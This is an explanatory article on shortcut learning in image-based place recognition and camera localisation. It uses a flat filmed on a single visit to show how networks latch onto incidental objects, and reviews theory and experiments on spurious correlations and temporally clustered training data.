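# Shortcut learning in image-based localisation models trained on small, temporally clustered datasets

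## What a shortcut is when a model must say where a photo was taken

Image-based localisation means working out from a photo's pixels where the camera stood. The answer can be a named place, a position on a map, or the exact position and viewing direction of the camera. Robots, self-driving cars and augmented-reality devices rely on it where satellite positioning fails or is too coarse. Investigators use it on photos of unknown origin, but it also threatens the privacy of people who post pictures online. Most current systems are neural networks trained on photos with known locations. Researchers call it a shortcut when such a network scores well by recognising something that happened to be in front of the camera that day instead of the place itself.

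Suppose someone walks once through a flat with a phone and films five rooms: kitchen, study, bedroom, living room and hallway. They take 200 frames of each room from the video, 1,000 in all, and train a network to name the room. A red backpack on a chair in the study appears in most of the study's frames and in no frame of any other room. A network that answers "study" whenever it detects the backpack gets those frames right, and so does a network that has learned the study's window and bookshelves. If the backpack is in the hallway the next day, the first network will answer "study" when it detects the backpack there, while the second will still recognise the study.

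### Three forms of the task

In the flat, the network chooses from a fixed list of five rooms by scoring each one and picking the room with the highest score. The same approach works for the whole planet. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of geolocation benchmarks, explains that classification methods divide the Earth into cells and train a network to pick the right one.

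A place recognition system searches a collection of images with known locations for the one most similar to a new photo. *NetVLAD* (Arandjelović, Gronat and colleagues, 2015), which introduced a widely adopted network design, sets out the steps. The network computes a function f that turns an image I into a fixed-length list of numbers, f(I), called a descriptor, which in *NetVLAD* has 4,096 entries after compression. The system computes descriptors for the whole collection in advance. For a new photo q, it computes f(q), measures the distance ‖f(q) − f(I)‖ to every stored descriptor, and returns the location of the nearest image. Training adjusts f so that a photo ends up closer to an image of the same place than to images from far away. The procedure does not reserve separate parts of the descriptor for walls and for furniture or bags, so anything f responds to can change the distance.

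Choosing and searching can overlap. *Evaluation of Visual Place Recognition Methods for Image Pair Retrieval* (Haitz, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems, CosPlace and EigenPlaces, that learn by sorting images into grid cells and are then used to produce descriptors for searching.

The most demanding form of the task is to estimate the camera pose, which consists of three numbers for position and three for orientation. Kendall, Grimes and Cipolla (2015) trained a network called *PoseNet* to output a pose directly from a single image. It was accurate to about 2 metres and 6 degrees in large outdoor scenes, and to about half a metre and 10 degrees indoors. Sattler, Zhou and colleagues (2019) argued in *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression* that this approach has more in common with looking up a similar image and copying its pose than with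 calculating the pose from geometry. Panek, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add in *A Guide to Structureless Visual Localization* that most such networks are not much more accurate than that kind of copying, and that they store the scene implicitly in their weights. If there was a backpack in the scene when someone filmed it, the weights may hold some trace of it, which nobody can delete the way they could delete an outdated image from a collection.

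All three forms depend on *reference images*, which are the images with known locations that a method trains on or searches. Large vision-language models, which take an image and a question in words, are the exception. Jiang and colleagues tested several of these models "zero-shot", meaning without giving them any reference images for the benchmark.

The usual score for place recognition is recall@1, the share of test photos whose top-ranked reference image was taken within 25 metres of where the test photo was taken. Recall@5 is more lenient, requiring only one of the top five reference images to be that close. On a street-view benchmark from Pittsburgh, Arandjelović and colleagues reached a recall@1 of 81.0% with a network they had trained for place recognition, against 55.0% for the same base network without that training.

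The 25-metre limit is a convention. Haitz and colleagues note that the Mapillary benchmark also requires the two cameras to point within 40 degrees of each other, and that some work on Nordland, a set of films from a Norwegian railway line, counts frames along the track instead of metres. Researchers also disagree about what a place is. The tutorial *Visual Place Recognition* (Schubert, Neubert and colleagues, 2023) treats two images as showing the same place only if they share visible content, while others go by position alone. In a small flat, the 25-metre rule would make every answer correct, so the evaluator has to compare room names instead. Whichever rule applies, the score depends only on where the matched image came from, not on which part of the photo produced the match.

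### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A *spurious correlation* is an association in the data between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. A *shortcut* is a spurious correlation that the trained model uses to make its predictions. Both definitions follow *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), which states them formally. It marks a subset of the input features as relevant to solving the task as intended, and calls any correlation between the target and a feature outside that subset spurious.

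A shortcut is a model's use of a spurious correlation in its data. In the 1,000 frames filmed in the flat, every frame that shows the red backpack was taken in the study. That correlation exists whether or not anyone trains a network on the frames, but showing that a particular network uses it takes a further experiment. The strength of the correlation does not show whether the network uses it or whether it is spurious. Steinmann and colleagues reject an earlier definition that reserved the word "spurious" for features that fail to predict the target, because even a perfect correlation can be spurious.

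In their account, some spurious correlations exist in the world and others come from how the data was collected. Waterbirds do spend more time near water than landbirds, so even an ideal sample of bird photos would link a watery background to the label "waterbird". A correlation comes from data collection when, for example, every waterbird photo carries a photographer's signature and no landbird photo does. The backpack resembles the signature, because its owner carries it from room to room and frames from random moments over a year would show it in several rooms. But if the owner nearly always drops it in the study, part of the correlation is in the world, and filming on more days would weaken it without removing it. Better sampling can therefore remove a correlation that comes from data collection, but can only weaken one that exists in the world.

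*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The paper demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing when the arrangement no longer held, because it had learned position and ignored shape.

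They also rank decision rules by how widely each one generalises, and the ranking applies to the flat. The rule "study if there is a floor" fails even on the training frames. A rule that memorises the noise in individual frames works only on those frames. The rule "study if there is a red backpack" also works on unseen frames from the same walk, but fails the next day. A rule based on the window and the shelves works on both days.

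Steinmann and colleagues built on this description by adding the origin of the correlation. The two accounts mostly agree, but they differ when an irrelevant feature happens to persist in every test that is run. No test then exposes the rule that relies on this feature, so the rule is not a shortcut by the standard of Geirhos and colleagues, even though the model should not be relying on the feature.

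The more recent *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if, given the core feature, it is dependent on the target in training and independent of it in deployment. In other words, it adds information about the target that the core feature lacks, but only during training. Applied strictly to the flat, this definition makes the backpack spurious only because of frames such as a close-up of the chair against a bare wall. In a wide shot of the study, the window and shelves already determine the answer, so the backpack adds no information. A network may still rely on the backpack in both kinds of frame. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that the field has no agreed formal definition. For localisation, the version by Steinmann and colleagues is the most convenient because it treats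 the dataset and the model separately.

### Visits and splits

A *visit* is one continuous occasion on which somebody photographed a place, however many frames they took. Each of the five rooms has 200 frames, all from one visit. A dataset is *temporally clustered* if the images of each place come from one or a few visits. The closest established terms come from Schubert and colleagues, who distinguish single-session matching, within one set of images, from multi-session matching, between sets recorded at different times or with different devices.

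Clustering can affect the training images, the searchable reference images and the test images separately. If the training images are clustered, the network may learn to give weight to anything that stayed in place while the photos were being taken, as Arandjelović and colleagues observed with parked cars in street-view images.

The reference images that a model searches can be temporally clustered even if its training data was not. Schubert and colleagues give the example of a robot that maps a building and a person who later, possibly years later, uses a phone to find their position there. The network may have been trained on images from many cities over many years, but its reference images of this building all come from a single tour. A photo of the hallway with the backpack in it could then match a reference frame of the study most closely, even if the network was never trained on images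 of the flat. The Tokyo 24/7 benchmark is a milder case. Its 76,000 street-view reference images were all taken in daytime, while its 315 query photos were taken with phones during the day, at sunset and at night.

Clustered test images can make the score misleadingly high or low. Suppose the owner of the flat films 1,000 test frames on one later afternoon. The backpack's position that afternoon affects hundreds of frames at once, so the test is closer to one independent trial per room than to 200.

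Whether a test can reveal a shortcut depends on how the evaluator divides the data. A *random split* assigns individual frames to training or testing at random, so one visit can supply both. Frames from the same second of video end up in both sets, and so does the backpack. Randomising is the standard way to make test data resemble training data, but as Geirhos and colleagues stress, results on such a test cannot show whether the model learned the intended rule or a shortcut. In a *visit-disjoint split*, no visit supplies both training and test images. The film of the flat cannot be split this way because it contains only one visit to each room. Moving that visit into the test set would leave the room without training frames, so the owner has to film again on another day.

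Arandjelović and colleagues divided Pittsburgh into separate areas for training and testing. This geographic split shows whether a descriptor works on streets that the network was not trained on, but it does not by itself guarantee that the test photos of a street and the reference images they are matched against come from different visits. In Pittsburgh they do, because the two sets were taken years apart.

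Returning to the same spot also doesn't help if the return comes too soon. In *Improving Place Recognition Using Dynamic Object Detection*, Muñoz and Dexter (2020) examined an 865-second drive through Málaga that produced 17,300 frames. The car passed some streets again after only a few seconds, when most of the parked cars were still there. In KITTI, another driving dataset, they found a return after 306 seconds on which nominally movable objects had not moved. These passes belong to one continuous drive and so count as one visit, but two drives five minutes apart would have much the same problem. A visit-disjoint split also doesn't remove what a photographer's separate visits have in common, which Jiang and colleagues measure as photographer leakage.

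### Which objects are incidental

The backpack is an *incidental object*, something visible on a visit that is not a lasting part of the place. Muñoz and Dexter similarly call an object dynamic if nobody can count on finding it in the same location at a later observation, even if it is motionless, like a parked car. *Memorable Maps* (2018) instead classifies objects by category, treating 21 of the 80 categories its detector recognises as highly dynamic. These include cars, pedestrians, trucks and animals, on the grounds that they make an image memorable but will not be there next time.

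A list of categories is easy to apply, but it gives the wrong answer for a car that has stood in the same spot for years. The car is on the list, yet for any photo from those years it is as dependable as a lamp post. Its usefulness depends on how long that particular car stays. Research on robot maps has moved in that direction. The method in *Which Objects Stay?* (2026) learns a survival rate for each object, starting from what is typical of objects that look like it. In the simplest model, where the chance of removal is constant and the average stay is τ, the object is still in place after a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). In an invented example, a backpack that stays three hours on average has a 97% chance of still being on the chair after five minutes and practically no chance after a week, while a shop sign that lasts eight years on average has an 88% chance of surviving the next twelve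 months.

Seasonal foliage does not fit that formula because it disappears and comes back. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues (2025) built *Perpetua* for such cases. It switches between one set of models for disappearance and another for reappearance. Arandjelović and colleagues consider two ways a network could handle vegetation, either by ignoring it or by learning a description of it that holds across the seasons.

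Whether a cue is a shortcut also depends on the scale of the question. *GeoRC* (2026) collected written reasoning from three expert players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where street-view images were taken. The players cited vegetation more than any other clue except infrastructure, such as poles and bollards. A tree's species is good evidence for a region at any time of year, but bare branches are poor evidence for a particular street corner in July.

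The name on a shop sign can identify one address until the business closes or moves, unless it belongs to a chain, but the sign's language remains a good clue to the country long afterwards. Vehicles are less useful at that scale. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) sorted the clues that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cited into 16 types. Vehicles were the least frequent type and were associated with large errors, probably because few vehicles are specific to a region and Street View blurs licence plates. The clues the model cited may not be the ones that determined its answers. Even so, a car or a bag is weak evidence of location in the world at large, and becomes strong evidence only in a small dataset where it appears in one place, as in the flat.

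The camera of a street-view vehicle is a harder case because it can be a shortcut without being an object in the scene. The players in *GeoRC* used "meta information", including the appearance of the Street View car, the quality of the camera and the known coverage of the map. These clues are legitimate in the game because every image comes from such a car. Jiang and colleagues note that images from one vehicle share camera sensors. A network could therefore learn the same kind of clue, which would not help it locate a tourist's phone photo of the same street.

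Whether a cue is legitimate therefore depends on how long it lasts relative to the time between the reference images and the photo in question, and on the conditions in which people will use the system. Steinmann and colleagues note more generally that the task determines which features are relevant, and Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". The backpack is a good landmark for a cleaning robot that maps the flat at two o'clock and has to find its way back half an hour later, but it is likely to mislead a system that has to work next month.

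### The network that learned the weather

The best-known illustration of a shortcut is a story about tanks. An army, usually the American one, trains a neural network to tell photos of woods with hidden tanks from photos of woods without them. The network correctly sorts photos that the researchers had held back, but fails on a new batch. All the tank photos turn out to date from a cloudy day and all the others from a sunny one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Each class came from a single visit, and the held-back photos came from the same two visits, so the shortcut worked on them too.

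The tank story probably never happened. The essayist Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions going back to the early 1990s and found no primary source for any of them. The versions disagree about the decade, whose tanks they were, the number of photos, which day was sunny, and whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows, the time of day or the development of the film. Gwern traces the likely origin to a talk in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled suggesting after the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did describe a matching project in 1964. By Kanal's account, it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports, and its method reduced the photos to edges, which may have removed overall brightness.

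Gwern accepts that biased datasets exist but thinks the danger is exaggerated, and doubts that a modern network would fail in this way. Developers now vary the brightness and colour of training images, start from networks that already respond to edges and shapes, and often use images from many people and cameras. These are good reasons for doubt with large datasets, but less so with small ones. The first two measures would make it harder for a network to rely on brightness alone, but would do little to stop it from relying on a backpack, which has its own edges and shape. Frames from one walk with one phone also lack the variety of images from many people and cameras.

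## Why one visit per place cannot separate the place from the objects in it

If a dataset has only one visit to each place, its images contain no evidence about whether a label refers to the place or to the objects that were there during the visit. This follows from how training uses labels, so it applies to every network.

When each place is visited only once, place and visit are the same variable. In the film of the flat, the frames labelled "study" are exactly the frames from the visit to the study. Anything that stayed the same during that visit and differed in the other rooms therefore predicts the room as well as the walls do. Examples include the backpack, the angle of the sun, the phone's exposure setting and a cupboard door left open.

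When each place is visited only once, at least two rules fit all the training frames. One, f_room, uses only lasting features such as windows and shelves. Another, f_visit, uses only features specific to that visit. The backpack alone is not enough for f_visit, because it is out of view in some of the study's frames, but a network can combine it with a jacket, a cable on the desk and the afternoon light.

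Training only compares the network's outputs with the labels. The standard procedure, *empirical risk minimisation*, adjusts a network f to minimise the average loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is a training frame, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ measures how wrong the output is. If f_room and f_visit give the same outputs on every training frame, their losses are equal. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes a similar point about a bird classifier, which receives images and labels but no information about what defines a waterbird.

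A random split cannot separate the two rules either, because both give the same predictions on test frames from the same visits. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious correlation can even lower the test loss when the test data resemble the training data. A developer who trains several networks and keeps the one with the best random-split score may therefore keep the one that relies most on the backpack.

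Suppose each room had contained a bag of a different colour. A network that tells the five bags apart would be trained on the same 1,000 frames, sorted into the same five groups, as a network that tells the rooms apart. A procedure that uses only the frames and their grouping would therefore produce the same network for both tasks. If somebody then moved the bags to different rooms, that network would fail at one or both tasks.

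The argument also applies to systems that search by descriptor, because the backpack can appear in both training images of a place if they come from the same visit.

The two losses will rarely be exactly equal, but the difference between them depends on how clearly each cue appears in these frames, not on how long the cue will last. According to the same survey, models tend to learn the shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

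Whether a network uses the backpack or the walls therefore depends on something other than the data, such as the network's design, its random starting weights or its earlier training. Some of these may make it more likely to use the walls, but a developer who relies on that is making an assumption they cannot confirm from the film.

### How many visits remove the perfect markers

A second visit helps because it gives each object a chance to be somewhere else. A calculation with invented numbers shows by how much. Suppose there are M places with k visits each, and m objects that might turn up. Each object is present on any visit with probability q, independently of everything else. It perfectly marks one given place if it is there on all k visits to that place, which has probability q^k, and missing on all k(M−1) visits to the other places, which has probability (1−q)^(k(M−1)). The expected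 number of perfect markers for that place is

m · q^k · (1−q)^(k(M−1)).

With five rooms, 1,000 objects and q = 0.2, the formula gives about 82 perfect markers per room after one visit, 6.7 after two and 0.55 after three. A thousand is not many if "objects" includes every detail a network might respond to, such as a cup or a shadow.

An average of 0.55 perfect markers per room after three visits still leaves about a 94% chance that at least one of the five rooms has one. A fourth visit lowers that chance to about 20%. With five rooms, q = 0.2 is the worst case, because q(1−q)⁴ is largest at q = 1/5. Rarer objects with q = 0.02 would leave 18 perfect markers per room after one visit and only 0.34 after two.

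The formula assumes that visits are independent, but objects that stay put between visits break this assumption. Let s be the probability that an object's presence or absence in a room carries over to the next visit; otherwise, it is redrawn at random. For objects that stay three hours on average, like the backpack in the earlier example, s is 97% if the owner comes back after five minutes. After this second visit, 78 of the 82 perfect markers remain.

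Independence also fails for unique objects, because if the red backpack is in the study, it cannot also be in the kitchen. Suppose that on each walk through the flat, each of the 1,000 objects is in exactly one of the five rooms, chosen at random. The chance that an object is in a given room is still 0.2, but its presence there now guarantees its absence from the other rooms, so the expected number of perfect markers rises to m · q^k.

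| Visits to each room | Independent objects | Visits five minutes apart | Objects that exist only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 82 | 200 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 78 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 75 | 8 |

The numbers in the table are illustrative. They show that the time between visits can matter more than the number of visits, and that the simple formula gives overly optimistic results for belongings that people carry around.

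### Why more frames do not help

Filming for longer does not replace a second visit. If n measurements have the same variance and every pair of them has correlation ρ, their average is as uncertain as the average of

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent measurements. Survey statisticians use this formula when they interview several people from the same household or school. In the flat, the measurement is whether the backpack is in the study, and it hardly changes from one frame to the next. With an illustrative ρ of 0.95, 200 frames count as 1.05 independent observations. Filming 20,000 frames would not improve on this, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. Ten well-separated visits with 20 frames each also produce 200 frames, but these count as about 10.5 observations.

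How correlated the frames are depends on what the network is supposed to learn from them. The camera's viewpoint changes from second to second, so a longer film of the study shows the room from more angles. This can help a network recognise the window when seen from the doorway, but it provides no further evidence about whether the backpack will be there next week.

### Cues that are usually right

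With several visits, most incidental cues fail somewhere in the training data, but many fail only rarely. In the example with three independent visits to each of five rooms, fewer than one object in 1,000 is present on every visit to the study and absent on every visit to the other rooms, but about eight in 1,000 fit this pattern on 14 of the 15 visits. A training example in which the cue points to the wrong label is a *counterexample*. A network could get the counterexamples right as well by using the lasting features, which researchers call *core features*, but networks often rely on the cue anyway.

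In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why models fail out of distribution, using tasks that ought to be easy. The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature determines the label completely and has the same distribution in training and at test time. The cue is a single number, +B or −B, whose sign matches the label in a share p of the training examples. Given the label, the core feature and the cue are independent, and the classifier receives them as separate inputs, so it does not have to disentangle them.

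In the simplest version, the core feature is also a single number, equal to y. The researchers first considered the *max-margin classifier*, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. For any p below 1, it gives the cue no weight, even if the data contain only one counterexample. When p = 1, which corresponds to one visit per place, the only kinds of example are (1, B) and (−1, −B), and the widest margin comes from weighting the core feature and the cue in the ratio 1 to B. With B = 1, the cue therefore gets the same weight as the core feature.

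With real images, where the core feature was a picture of a handwritten digit, the max-margin classifier did rely on the cue, and its accuracy on test images with the cue reversed fell steadily as p rose. Nagarajan and colleagues explain this by the size, or norm, of the classifier's weights. They observed that separating more images by a fixed margin takes larger weights, possibly because a larger set contains more difficult images. A classifier that ignores the cue needs weights w_all large enough to separate the whole dataset. One that uses the cue for most images needs only the smaller weights w_min, which separate the counterexamples, plus some weight on the cue. The max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights overall, so it uses the cue.

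They call this gap between w_min and w_all a *geometric skew*. With r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and B = 1, their theorem limits the weight on the cue, w_sp, to the range

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1.

The cue's weight is at least 0.6 when r is 0.04 and at most 0.11 when r is 0.9. As counterexamples disappear, r falls towards zero and the lower limit on the cue's weight approaches 1. Reversing the cue then lowers the margin from about 1 to about −1, which turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

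A *statistical skew* arises because training stops after a finite time. Networks learn by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that each reduce the loss. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so the majority dominates the adjustments and the cue's weight grows in proportion to 2p − 1. Later adjustments work against this, but they get smaller as the loss falls. In the simplest version with B = 1 and an exponential loss, the ratio of the cue's weight to the core feature's weight after training time t is

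(a − d) / (a + d),

where a = ln(1 + 2pt) comes from the examples in which the cue agrees with the label, and d = ln(1 + 2t − 2pt) comes from the counterexamples. For p = 0.9, the ratio is 0.26 at t = 100 and still 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. For p = 1, d is zero, so the ratio stays at 1 however long the training lasts.

To isolate the statistical skew, the researchers built two datasets from the same pictures of digits. In the control set, each picture appeared once with a cue that agreed with the label and once with a cue that disagreed. They made the second set from the control set by duplicating the pictures with the agreeing cue until these outnumbered the rest by ten to one. Copies do not change the geometry, because they add no new points, but a neural network trained on the second set was still less robust when the cue changed. They got the same result with CIFAR-10, a collection of small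 photos of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, using a coloured line across the photo as the cue.

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. The experiment suggests that if someone films the study for ten minutes on Monday and one minute on Tuesday, the extra Monday frames could do harm by making a network rely more on Monday's objects.

The same paper also describes a failure in which the cue had no visible link to the label. The researchers coloured photos of cats and dogs at random, making about 99.9% of them bluish and the rest greenish. A network trained on these photos lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy when all the test photos were greenish. This matters for localisation because a new phone can change the colours of every photo, even if the old phone's colours never distinguished one room from another.

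### Simple cues and available cues

Another explanation for the reliance on cues is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find the simplest rule that works. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made this idea precise by measuring a feature's simplicity as the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature alone.

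They then trained networks on data with one feature that needed a single straight boundary and up to 249 features that each needed a four-piece boundary. Every feature predicted the label perfectly. To see which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 249 others made no difference. In an image version, each picture showed a handwritten zero above a car or a handwritten one above a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when the vehicles were the only cue.

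The networks used only the simple feature even when it was right 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right, and they scored about 95%. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

These experiments give reason to expect a model to rely on incidental objects only if such objects are simpler to recognise than places. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features are simple. A red backpack in front of a pale wall is plausibly simpler to recognise than the arrangement of the shelves. But if the study is the only room with green walls, the simplest rule is to identify it by wall colour, which also works on later visits.

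Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) from its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it). Because some reliance on an informative cue is reasonable, they measured how far a network's reliance exceeded that of the statistically optimal classifier. In one experiment, they trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape indicated the label. The larger the circle was relative to the square, the more the network relied on the circle's colour. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network relied on its colour more than the optimal classifier would, even if that colour was the less reliable guide.

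They also proved, using an approximation for very wide networks with one hidden layer, that availability biases a network with the usual nonlinear units but not a purely linear one. The classifiers in Nagarajan and colleagues' theorems are linear and still rely on the cue, so skews and availability must be separate causes of this reliance.

The effect also appears in more natural pictures. The Waterbirds dataset combines photos of birds with backgrounds of land or water. Hermann and colleagues made the background less available by enlarging the bird or by removing patches or colour from the background. Each change improved accuracy on birds in the "wrong" surroundings. The background also influenced networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, so starting from a pretrained network does not fully protect against the effect.

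In a wide shot of the study, the walls cover many more pixels than the backpack, so a model should be more likely to rely on the walls. A low evening sun or the phone's white balance can tint every pixel, so the easiest way to recognise a particular visit may be the image's overall tint rather than any object.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a cue's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, so availability and predictivity are not fully independent. If that holds for localisation, visiting each place only once makes incidental cues both more predictive and more available. The paper also found that when there are several shortcuts, measuring availability can miss those the network learns later. This is a problem for localisation because a single visit supplies many cues at once.

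### Memorised exceptions

Counterexamples have less influence if a network can memorise them one by one. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied *overparameterised* models, which are large enough to fit every training example. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits in which few men are blond. They gave rare combinations, such as blond men, more weight in the loss to counteract the imbalance, then measured each model's error on the group it handled worst.

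The smallest model got 25.6% of that group's test images wrong. The largest models made no errors on the training images but got over 60% of the group's test images wrong, even though they did better than the small model on average. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for the models that fitted all the training images.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training tends towards solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. A model that uses the cue has to memorise only the counterexamples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise every example in which that feature is unclear. If counterexamples are rare and the core feature is noisy, using the cue takes less memorising. In the flat, the core feature is unclear in the close-up of the chair against a bare wall.

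They proved this for a linear model, under conditions that include at least 2,000 agreeing examples for every counterexample. When the model has enough capacity to memorise examples, it gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, which is worse than guessing.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, showed that memorisation can keep a classifier relying on a spurious cue. In their simulation, the cue agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and was easier to learn than the core feature. When examples had no individual details, the classifier first learned the cue and then moved to the core feature, because that was the only way to get the remaining 10% right. When each example also contained its own random details, the classifier used them to memorise the exceptions and kept relying on the cue.

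Suppose the owner of the flat returns once and films 20 frames with the backpack in the hallway. A large network could memorise those 20 frames by their individual details and continue to answer "study" wherever else the backpack appears. A perfect score on the 20 frames would therefore not show that the network had learned to ignore the backpack.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced such memorisation to a small set of neurons that strongly affected a network's training accuracy on rare examples but had little effect on common ones. The networks did well on the rare examples they were trained on but poorly on new examples of the same kind.

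### How rare counterexamples can be

A network can ignore counterexamples even when it cannot memorise them. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a small nonlinear network that receives new examples at every step. The correct label depends on whether two input values differ, which no linear rule can compute. A third value matches the label in all but a share λ of the examples.

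The network learns the cue first, and its weight on the cue grows exponentially. Once the network is confident about most examples, they contribute very little to further adjustments, and it stops learning the correct rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if λ is small enough relative to the number of input values, the network ends up right on almost all examples where the cue agrees with the label and wrong on almost all the others. This happens even when the training would have been enough to learn the correct rule without the cue.

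With a larger fixed share of counterexamples, the correct rule did overtake the cue in their simulations, although part of the network kept responding to the cue. They also derived the time this takes in an idealised case with a single neuron. Once the cue's weight has settled, the weight on the correct rule grows at the rate

2λ(1−λ) ln((1−λ)/λ).

If that weight starts at 0.01, the correct rule catches up after about 13 units of training time when 10% of the examples are counterexamples, 59 units at 1% and 404 at 0.1%. The rate approaches zero as λ does, so without counterexamples the correct rule never catches up.

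*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for an approximation that describes very wide networks, that a model learns spurious features faster than core features early in training.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* concludes that the later stage of training favours the shortcut if every adjustment uses the whole dataset, but the core feature if each uses a small random batch. In its experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it. The theory assumes that separate parts of the network for the shortcut and the core feature have already formed. It does not directly contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose theorem requires large batches. But if the owner filmed each room only once, no batch of any size contains a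 counterexample, such as a frame of the backpack in another room.

### When the data decide and when the learner does

Both confounded data and the learner's preferences can explain a shortcut. Which of them decides the outcome depends mainly on the counterexamples.

With one visit per place, no training images separate the place from the objects in it, so the learner's inductive biases determine which it uses. It may still learn to recognise the place, since the walls may be simpler or more available features than anything incidental, and earlier training on images from many visits may have made the network respond mostly to buildings. But improving the learner cannot solve the problem in general, because a customer who wanted to tell bags apart, rather than places, would supply exactly the same data.

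With a few visits, the data contain evidence that the backpack does not identify the place, but the network may not use that evidence. The outcome depends on model size, training time and the number of frames from each visit. The number of counterexamples needed depends on which features the network tends to learn. None of the studies above trained a network to recognise places, so they cannot establish that number for a flat or a street.

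The data matter most when counterexamples are about as common as agreeing examples. Sagawa and colleagues discarded all but 3.4% of the CelebA training images so that every group was the same size. A large model trained on the remaining images misclassified 15.1% of the worst group, compared with over 60% for large models trained on all the images. A model can still rely somewhat on a cue even when the data are balanced. In the balanced version of Nagarajan and colleagues' experiment with photos, the coloured line carried no information about the label, yet changing it still affected the network's accuracy. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect this comes from how neural networks learn, which their theory of linear classifiers does not cover.

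## Experiments that change only the training data

Arandjelović and colleagues trained two versions of a network to recognise places in Pittsburgh. The matching images in each training example were taken at the same time for one version and in different years for the other. On the same test photos, the first version reached a recall@1 of 38.7% and the second reached 68.5%. This is the most direct evidence that a place recognition network learns something less useful when its matching images were taken at the same time.

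### How a network learns from matching images

Each training example consists of a query photo q, several images taken within 10 metres of it (p₁, p₂ and so on) and several taken more than 25 metres away (n₁, n₂ and so on). A *triplet ranking loss* measures how far the network is from placing q closer to a nearby image than to any distant one:

L = Σⱼ max(0, minᵢ d²(q, pᵢ) + m − d²(q, nⱼ))

Here d is the distance between two descriptors, and m is a margin, which the researchers set to 0.1. If the best-matching nearby image is at a squared distance of 0.30 and a distant image is at 0.35, the distant image adds 0.30 + 0.1 − 0.35 = 0.05 to the loss. A distant image at 0.50 adds nothing, because 0.50 is more than 0.30 + 0.1.

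The formula uses only the best match among the nearby images because satellite positioning does not record which way a camera was pointing, so two images taken a metre apart may show opposite sides of the street. Most distant images look so unlike the query that they add nothing to the loss, so the researchers searched for difficult ones. For each query, they drew 1,000 distant images at random and kept the ten whose descriptors were closest to the query's, along with the ten most difficult from the previous round.

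The loss formula does not include time, so time affects training only through the choice of images. If the query and a nearby image come from the same drive, a car parked at the kerb appears in both, and probably in none of the distant images. A descriptor that responds to this car lowers the loss, because it brings the matching pair together and keeps distant images away. If the nearby image is from another year, the car is gone, and the same response raises the loss by pushing the pair apart.

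### The gap and the parked cars

The network was AlexNet, an early image network pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers combined its outputs by *max pooling*, which keeps only the strongest response to each feature in the image. The test set, Pitts30k-val, has 7,608 queries and 10,000 reference images, with the two groups taken years apart.

| Training of the network | Recall@1 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
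| ImageNet only | 33.5% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet, then Pittsburgh images from the same time | 38.7% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet, then Pittsburgh images from different times | 68.5% | 90.8% |

Same-time training improved recall@1 by only about 15% as much as different-time training did. It did not improve recall@10, which measures how often the network's top ten results include the right place.

Arandjelović and colleagues explain that the network learns to rely on features such as parked cars, because the same cars appear in all the images of a place. The loss rewards this, as shown above, but the comparison measured the effect of time as a whole. Over several years, the light, weather, season and vegetation change along with the cars, and a network trained on same-time images is not exposed to any of these changes.

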